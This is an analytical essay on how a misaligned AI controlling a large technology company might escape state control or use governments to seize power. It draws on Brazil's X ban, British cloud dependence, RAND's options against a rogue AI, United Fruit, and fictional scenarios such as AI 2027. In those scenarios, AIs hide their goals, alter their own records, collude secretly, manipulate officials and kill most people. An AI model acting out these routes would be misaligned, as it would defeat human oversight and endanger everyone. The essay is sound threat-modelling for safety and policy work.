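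X reappeared for many users on 18 September after it moved its traffic to Cloudflare, a network that also carries many other websites. Providers could not block Cloudflare without also blocking those sites, but Cloudflare helped the regulator separate X's traffic from the rest. X then named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its fines. Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October, 41 days after his ultimatum.

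Moraes got most of his leverage from Starlink, because Brazil was a host state to Starlink but hardly more than a customer state to X. The companies were also fairly easy to act against. Brazilians could do without X, and millions of them joined its rivals. Starlink mattered more to remote parts of the Amazon, but it had fewer than 250,000 Brazilian customers and never threatened to cut them off. Both companies wanted to keep doing business in Brazil. A misaligned AI might not care about that, and it might have responded to the first order by cutting off Starlink service in the Amazon.

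### Britain's reliance on Amazon and Microsoft

Britain can act against far more of the operations of Amazon and Microsoft than Brazil could of X's, because both companies have data centres in Britain, but it would also find it much harder to do without them. An MP told the House of Commons in March 2026 that Amazon Web Services had 40 to 50 per cent of the British cloud market and Microsoft 30 per cent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, quotes Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science, innovation and technology committee, as saying that the two companies may supply up to 80 per cent of the cloud services the government buys. She added that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence".

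Even the amount the government spends is unclear. The Straits Times gives the committee's estimate as about £1 billion a year, while Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026) puts it at about £10 billion. In March 2026, the tax authority gave AWS, the only bidder, a ten-year contract worth roughly £472 million. Hospitals are also moving patient records to American clouds.

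According to Computer Weekly, the committee's June report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), warned of dangerous levels of "lock-in", the high cost of changing supplier. Long contracts and file formats that only one company's software can read raise that cost.

Onwurah mainly fears the American government. She told Bloomberg that the CLOUD Act of 2018 gives it a legal "kill switch". But that Act is about access to data, and an order to withdraw services would more probably rest on sanctions or export controls. The House of Lords Library cites Matthias Bauer, who directs a trade policy think tank in Brussels and is "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would switch off European or British services.

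If a misaligned AI controlled AWS, the American power that worries Onwurah would be one of Britain's best protections, because the American government could order the whole company to stop operating. But Britain would have to persuade it to do so, perhaps while the AI was advising American officials too. Britain could send police to shut down AWS's London data centres the same day without American help, but it would then have to collect taxes and treat patients without the systems it had switched off. Officials do not know how much they depend on AWS, so they cannot say how badly that would go.

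### When the defence is the company's own AI

In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a dependence that would be harder to escape. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find and fix security flaws as fast as other AI systems discover them. Auditors may need it to spot fraud, and armies may need it to defend against drones.

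The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, so a government can choose between similar products. Cotra thinks this could change once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. She thinks the leader's AI might then be so much better than anything else that no institution or rival system could defend against it, and people might have to rely entirely on that AI to protect them from it.

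The police and the army would then depend on a single company. If its AI were secretly loyal to the chief executive, Cotra says, the government would in effect be run by double agents. Her main concern is the company's own power, which she thinks would be dangerous even if nobody had built a misaligned AI. If the AI were misaligned, the government would be asking the same AI that was attacking it for protection.

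Cotra's conclusion holds only if one company pulls ahead quickly, nobody else has an AI of similar ability, and the government cannot defend itself without AI. The leading companies have recently been close in ability, which is some evidence against the first two conditions, though Cotra argues that faster research would end this closeness. In early 2026 the Pentagon could shut out Anthropic because other companies sold comparable models. A rival company's AI would be less help to the government if it was misaligned too. Cotra suggests that American and Chinese military AIs with different goals might still cooperate against both governments.

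Governments would need AI for some kinds of defence, mainly against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, such as a flood of newly discovered software flaws. People can disconnect a building from the electricity grid without a superhuman AI, but a government might need one to realise that it should, because the evidence could be buried in millions of log entries. Researchers have suggested using an older, weaker model that people trust to watch a newer one, but this would also fail if the newer model were sufficiently more capable.

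### A race against a coalition

Governments and companies that could not stop an AI separately might do so together. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a LessWrong essay from August 2026, treats this as a race. It followed a public argument between the investor Gavin Baker and two people from Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about whether one company could come to dominate the rest. By "escape velocity" the essay means a level of power that sustains itself. A company that reaches it before its opponents can recognise the threat, combine and act will dominate them. In other words, the company wins if:

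time to reach escape velocity < time to recognise the threat + time to combine + time to act

Whether a company's opponents could stop it depends heavily on how fast its power grows. Suppose the company starts with 1 per cent of their combined power and must match them to escape their control. If their power stays constant, the company needs about 6.6 doublings. That would take less than seven months if its power doubled every month, and more than six and a half years if it doubled every year. Opponents who need two years to organise would be too late in the first case, but would have more than four years to spare in the second.

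The essay supports the model with history. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan did well while they expanded faster than their enemies could unite, and lost once they slowed. Even the United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Germany. These examples are less reassuring than they look. Napoleon defeated several coalitions before one defeated him. The Soviet Union and the United States entered the Second World War because Germany and Japan attacked them, not because they had recognised the danger and agreed to act. An AI that avoided attacking anyone might give its opponents no such reason to unite.

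The essay also cites early signs of resistance to Anthropic, including Meta's price cuts, cooperation among large AI companies on open models, and the company's disputes with the American government. But price cuts are ordinary competition, and they are weak evidence that rivals would unite against a seizure of power. According to the essay, Anthropic's opponents together are still stronger than the company. It recommends tracking AI companies' revenue growth, but revenue would not show whether a company could resist the police.

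A commenter on the essay added a reason to expect the company to do better than past conquerors. Organisations usually become harder to manage as they grow, because people misunderstand one another and pursue their own interests. Copies of one AI might have much less of this trouble, and might coordinate better than people or AIs from different companies. Another participant agreed, reasoning that obedient copies can delegate work to one another and copies with the same values can trust one another.

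The Hugging Face intrusion gives some support to this, since the agents organised a joint attack within days, which a coalition of governments could hardly do. But their cooperation had limits, so copying an AI does not guarantee good coordination. A coalition could have a worse problem if its members all took advice from copies of the same AI, since that AI might then be on both sides of the negotiations.

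### What a company could not take away

A company cannot move its data centres out of a state's reach at short notice, however fast it grows or however well its AI copies cooperate. The data centres also need a great deal of electricity, but cutting the grid connection may not stop them at once, because most have diesel generators with fuel for a day or more, and some of the newest have gas turbines on site. The police would have to cut off the fuel supply too, which would be slow but would not require the company's help.

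Rival companies would gain customers by helping a government, and their engineers understand how such systems work. But they could not take over all of AWS's work immediately. Even Alphabet is short of computing capacity, so no rival has enough idle machines.

Governments would also need ways to communicate that the AI could not interrupt. Military radios and isolated networks would let a few thousand people coordinate a shutdown even if ordinary services failed. But some older alternatives are disappearing. British councils switched to phone calls during Microsoft's November outage, but Britain plans to close its traditional landline network in January 2027, after which calls will depend on internet connections.

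These advantages are greatest before the AI has copied itself widely or secured its own electricity and communications. A government is therefore more likely to succeed if it acts early, on incomplete evidence, but that is also when it is most likely to be wrong and to cause a needless national outage.

### If the AI has spread beyond the company

Once copies of the AI were running in many countries, closing one company would not be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three things the United States might then try. He assumed an AI that threatened the government or human survival and could keep running without people to maintain it.

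The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would have a strong effect over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulse might not destroy the intended machines, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens it tenfold. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

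Another option is to shut down the internet. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all the servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the addresses and carry on. The government could instead cut physical connections. There are over 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, though never all of it.

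He does not estimate the total cost, but banking, traffic control, emergency services and parts of the armed forces all use the internet. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that search without the internet.

The third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue AI. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needs. Others would hunt for copies of it and delete them. The hunters might have an advantage because they could have whole data centres to themselves, while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could. But people would need to restrict the hunters to keep control of them, and the restrictions might leave them too weak to win. Removing the restrictions would create a second dangerous AI, a dilemma much like the one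 Cotra describes.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with one another in advance. His study excludes local measures, but he notes that cutting power to a group of data centres would do less harm where authorities can identify specific targets. Switching off AWS would be a disaster for Britain, but a far milder one than any of the three measures would cause. A government that waited because it was unwilling to lose one company's services might later have to choose among Vermeer's three measures.

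### Ways to depend less

One of Cotra's two proposals for the case where one AI company is far ahead would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that governments and rivals are never far behind. This would help if the company were the danger and its model were sound, but it would put copies of a misaligned model in more places. The rule would be nearly the opposite of what the June 2026 directive required, and it would conflict with attempts to keep dangerous abilities away from the public.

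The second proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. The controls could make it much harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. The training would do less against a misaligned AI, because its developers have already failed to give it the goals they intended. Cotra says both proposals would need an outside body to check that companies complied.

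Governments can also buy from several suppliers, but keeping a second cloud ready for an emergency means paying for much of the same service twice. According to Computer Weekly, the British committee wants open file formats, targets for the number of suppliers, and a public record of contracts and when departments can leave them. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, doubts that ministers will adopt more than a few of the recommendations. Like a breakup, the recommendations would not help much if every supplier used the same AI.

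A government that used a domestic cloud provider would have a home state's legal powers over it. France moved its national health data from Microsoft to Scaleway, a French provider, in April 2026, according to The Straits Times. American companies offer "sovereign" clouds in Europe, but the companies remain subject to American law. Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent.

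European cloud providers are small. OVHcloud, one of the largest, had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, while AWS had $128 billion. Onwurah thinks Britain is unlikely to build a competitor alone and should work with France and Germany. A domestic provider would also probably buy American chips and might use an American AI model to write its software, so a misaligned model could still get into its systems.

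The north German state of Schleswig-Holstein shows how long it can take to leave a supplier. Its parliament decided in 2020 to use open-source software, which anyone can inspect and modify, according to a presentation by DigitalHub.SH. MSPoweruser's *A German state will once again try and replace Microsoft Office* describes an early plan to replace Office and Windows on 25,000 computers by the end of 2026. The German computer magazine c't (2025) reported that, according to the state government, the free office package LibreOffice was already on all of its nearly 30,000 workstations, while many other parts of the change were still being prepared or tested.

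Digital Watch's *German state pushes digital sovereignty* reports that 24,000 employees were using the new set-up by September 2025 and gives 2029 as the target for most of what remains. heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that the state's ministry expects to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year. The migration caused problems and complaints at first, and in April 2026 the state was still working on replacements for Windows and its telephone system.

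Schleswig-Holstein has about 3 million people, and Microsoft did nothing to stop it from leaving. The state was mostly replacing office programs and email, which already had free alternatives. Moving a national tax system off AWS would be a much larger job. A government could abandon a supplier in days if it had to, but it would lose many services until it finished migrating.

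## Would the AI still need a state?

Governments can protect a company as well as shut it down, so a misaligned AI in control of a large technology company might try to use governments instead of defeating them. It might also get help from other companies' AI systems. The table sets out four ways the AI could go from controlling one company to holding worldwide power.

| Route | What must go right for the AI | Where people might notice | Who could stop it |
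|---|---|---|---|
| The company acts alone | It becomes stronger than every government before any of them uses force | New factories, electricity use, weapons tests, threats to customers | The home state above all, then host states and key suppliers |
| It takes control of its home state | Leaders follow its advice, the armed forces use its systems, and other countries fail to respond | Engineers at the company, military testers, rivals of the leaders it advises | Courts, legislators and soldiers at home; other nuclear powers |
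| It supplies many governments and armies | Many states buy the same AI, none discovers its real goals, and the copies act together | Any buyer's tests, or a copy that acts too early | Any strong state that uses a different AI |
| AIs of rival companies and states cooperate | Several AIs are misaligned, can communicate secretly and keep their bargains | Hidden messages, or oddly similar advice to opposing governments | An AI that sides with people; governments that compare evidence |

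A company would avoid using a state's power only if it acted alone, and even then it might end up governing a state itself. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a chief executive has his robots build a drone army and ends up declaring himself acting head of state. His drones patrol one capital, and every other country still has its own government and army.

### Starting with the leading country

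Davidson and his co-authors suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and then use that country to gain power over the rest. *AI-enabled coups* argues that very rapid AI progress might make one country far stronger than all the others, in which case whoever seized that country would also gain its lead.

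The suggestion is about people, but it applies at least as well to an AI. An American company's home state is currently also the leading country. An AI in such a company would have most reason to fear the same government that was most worth capturing, and the company would already have contracts and contacts there.

The AI would still need control of soldiers or weapons. In one of the report's examples, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers are under pressure to deliver quickly, so they train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots may then carry out an illegal order, which a misaligned AI advising the head of state could suggest.

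A coup in the leading country would be difficult. The report counts over 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An open coup would also alert Russia and China, which might act before the new ruler could extend America's lead. A slow rise through the White House, as in Kastner's scenario, would give them less warning.

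### United Fruit and the coup in Guatemala

A company may not need to control its home state if it can get the state to fight for it. The usual example is the United Fruit Company of Boston, which owned over 550,000 acres of Guatemala by the early 1950s. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz began giving undeveloped land to landless farmworkers. His government offered United Fruit $600,000 in compensation, based on the low values the company had declared to avoid taxes, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004).

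United Fruit had been complaining to American officials since 1945. The historian Aaron Coy Moulton describes in Jamaica Gleaner's *Before Venezuela’s oil, there were Guatemala’s bananas* (2026) how its lobbyists presented Guatemala's reforms as a communist plot. In February 1949 several members of Congress repeated points from company memos, two of them in identical words, and none mentioned bananas. The company also hired the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays, who gave American journalists material that portrayed Guatemala as a Soviet puppet.

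In 1953 the Eisenhower administration authorised the CIA to overthrow Árbenz. In a review for History Cooperative, the historian Stephen Streeter writes that Carlos Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras in June 1954 with several hundred men and the CIA's support. The Guatemalan army could easily have beaten them, but most officers chose not to fight, partly because they feared that winning would bring a much larger American intervention. Árbenz resigned on 27 June, and Castillo Armas returned United Fruit's land.

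Historians disagree about how much United Fruit mattered. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer called its role "decisive" because they thought Washington would probably have ignored Guatemala if the company had not exaggerated the communist threat. Richard Immerman blamed officials who mistook nationalism for communism. Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed leading Guatemalan communists, found that Árbenz did sympathise with them and that the Eisenhower administration treated the company's troubles as secondary. José Manuel Fortuny, who had led the Guatemalan communists, said the Americans would have overthrown the government even if Guatemala had grown no bananas.

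Streeter rejects the claim that United Fruit masterminded the coup, though the company had not opened its archives when he wrote. In *The United Fruit Lobby*, Marshall (2024) agrees that fear of communism mattered most, but thinks historians should reassess the company's influence under President Truman. In *Caribbean Blood Pacts*, Moulton (2026) emphasises the role of Guatemalan reactionaries and the region's dictators.

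Some of the evidence fits more than one of these views. In May 1954 the American ambassador advised Washington to play down the fruit company's problem and concentrate on communism, according to a telegram in a College of Wooster collection. He may have cared more about communism or thought it made a better public reason.

The US government soon turned against United Fruit. Another document in the College of Wooster collection records that the National Security Council had asked the Justice Department, on national security grounds, to hold back an antitrust suit against the company. The department sued immediately after the coup, and Time reported that the department wanted to break up the company's structure.

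A misaligned AI could try the same method by persuading a government that the AI's opponents were the government's enemies. This would be easiest if officials already half believed it, as they did in 1954. But United Fruit could not give the CIA orders or stop the lawsuit. An AI that relied on a government's army without controlling it would risk losing the army's help as soon as the government's priorities changed.

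### Supplying many governments

A misaligned AI could have its company supply copies of it to many governments and armies, then have all the copies act at once. That way, it would not have to take over one state and then face the others.

Armies might end up with the same system even if they could choose between several. In another scenario from *AI-enabled coups*, several companies sell AI systems that give strategic advice to a country's military, but most personnel use the best one. A few officers hack it and make it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support, so hardly anyone resists. A misaligned AI that had supplied the system would not need to hack it.

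The AI would find it harder to hide its goals as more armies bought it. Suppose 20 armies bought it and each had a 5 per cent chance of discovering its real goals. If those chances were independent, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one army discovered the goals. The true chance would be lower if the armies used similar tests, because they would tend to miss the same things. But one discovery could warn everybody. The United States and China are also very unlikely to buy military AI from each other, so a single supplier would probably be unable to sell to at least one of the two strongest armies.

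*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario written with the AI Futures Project around the start of 2026, describes an AI that turns to governments after losing its company. The US president orders the company, OpenBrain, to shut down the AI, Agent-4, but copies have already escaped abroad. Agent-4 offers to help several dozen governments resist American dominance. It approaches governments first because they have armies, infrastructure, and most of the computing power outside its reach.

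The United States responds by threatening sanctions and offering a share of its AI computing power to countries that let it inspect their data centres. Over a dozen countries refuse and start using Agent-4. As tension rises, many of them let Agent-4 choose targets for drones and missiles. They know the United States considers Agent-4 misaligned, but they fear the United States more than they fear the AI. That motive is believable, although a government could use such an AI for research without giving it weapons.

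### Cooperation between rival AIs

In the same scenario, Agent-4 also allies with Deep-2, the AI of China's leading company. Their goals differ, so each has reason to worry that the other will cheat. They first combine copies of themselves into a joint system that neither can easily leave, and later help design a new AI to enforce their agreement.

The two misaligned AIs estimate that even together they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, a number invented for the story. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the United States limits its retaliation and the world war the AIs had hoped for does not follow. They settle for a deal with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to people. They get three quarters of outer space, and people keep the Earth and the rest of space.

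The AIs' plan depends on people not having a capable AI of their own. It also depends on two misaligned AIs trusting each other rather than reporting each other to people in return for better treatment. There is little real evidence on whether they would, since the agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face break-in were not rivals.

Governments could use one AI to investigate another, but the results might be hard to interpret. In the scenario, Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human scientists cannot tell for certain which AI is right. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

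### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and its "race" ending combines most of these methods. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that researchers at OpenBrain suspect Agent-4 of working against them. The US government sets up an oversight committee with the company's leaders. The committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, partly because the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

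In the scenario, Agent-5 enters the government as an adviser. By December, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult it directly, and most people with access spend hours a day with it. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still manage to "pull the plug", so it waits. Meanwhile it gives good advice, trades favours and plays down arguments for restricting it. According to the scenario's notes, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

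In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against people. Both countries bring AI into their armed forces and create special economic zones where it directs factory construction. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

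In 2029 the AIs arrange a peace agreement under which a new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe it will serve the United States and China, but it serves the two AIs. It expands the robot economy until people are in its way, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

AI 2027 is a story, not evidence that any of these events would happen. It compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war, and it includes another ending in which people keep control. But the story shows how much the AI needs from governments. If two members of the committee had changed their votes, Agent-4 would have lost. Agent-5 uses the company to reach officials, then depends on them for weapons, land and permission to build.

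### Company or state?

A company would give an AI more reach abroad than a government would, because a government's authority mostly ends at its borders. Many countries that would never let American officials run their computers buy Microsoft's software. However, a government can give orders to all its country's companies, so an AI that controlled the American government might be able to use the foreign reach of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Visa together.

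States have nearly all the military force. They also have more legitimacy than companies, meaning that people are more likely to accept their right to give orders. Most people would let a police officer arrest them but would resist a company's security guard. An AI could use a state's legitimacy only while people believed that their own leaders were in charge. If soldiers and civil servants learned otherwise, they might stop obeying.

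At first, secrecy would be easier in a company, which can keep its research confidential and has no parliamentary opposition asking questions. Once the AI needed weapons factories, a state would hide them better, because it can classify a weapons programme, close off the site and imprison people who talk about it. But an AI in a government would also have to deceive foreign spies, who take more interest in armies than in most companies.

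A state is much more likely than a company to survive an attack. One government can take away a company's servers, bank accounts and managers with a single order, but nobody can shut down a nuclear-armed state without risking a catastrophic war. The AI's own position in that state might be less secure, since a new president could dismiss the officials who relied on it. If the AI also still controlled a company, it could use the company to recover.

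### How far could it get without a state?

An AI could take control of a company, build up money and computing power, and gain customers in most countries without controlling any government. After that it would need either an army or protection from other people's armies. Such a takeover might therefore begin without a state, but it would probably need one later.

The AI might not need a state in two cases. First, a company might outgrow every country before any government acted, although Davidson considers this unlikely. Second, the AI might want only to kill people or leave them permanently helpless, which would not require legitimacy or an occupying army. It would still need power stations, chip factories and repairs afterwards, and no company can yet provide these without human workers. In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only after it has a robot economy, which two governments helped it build.

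If the AI kept people alive, it would also have to govern them. It would need to stop rivals from arming, put down revolts and decide who could use what. If its company did all this and people came to accept the company's right to use force, the company would meet Weber's definition of a state, even if the AI had never captured an existing one.
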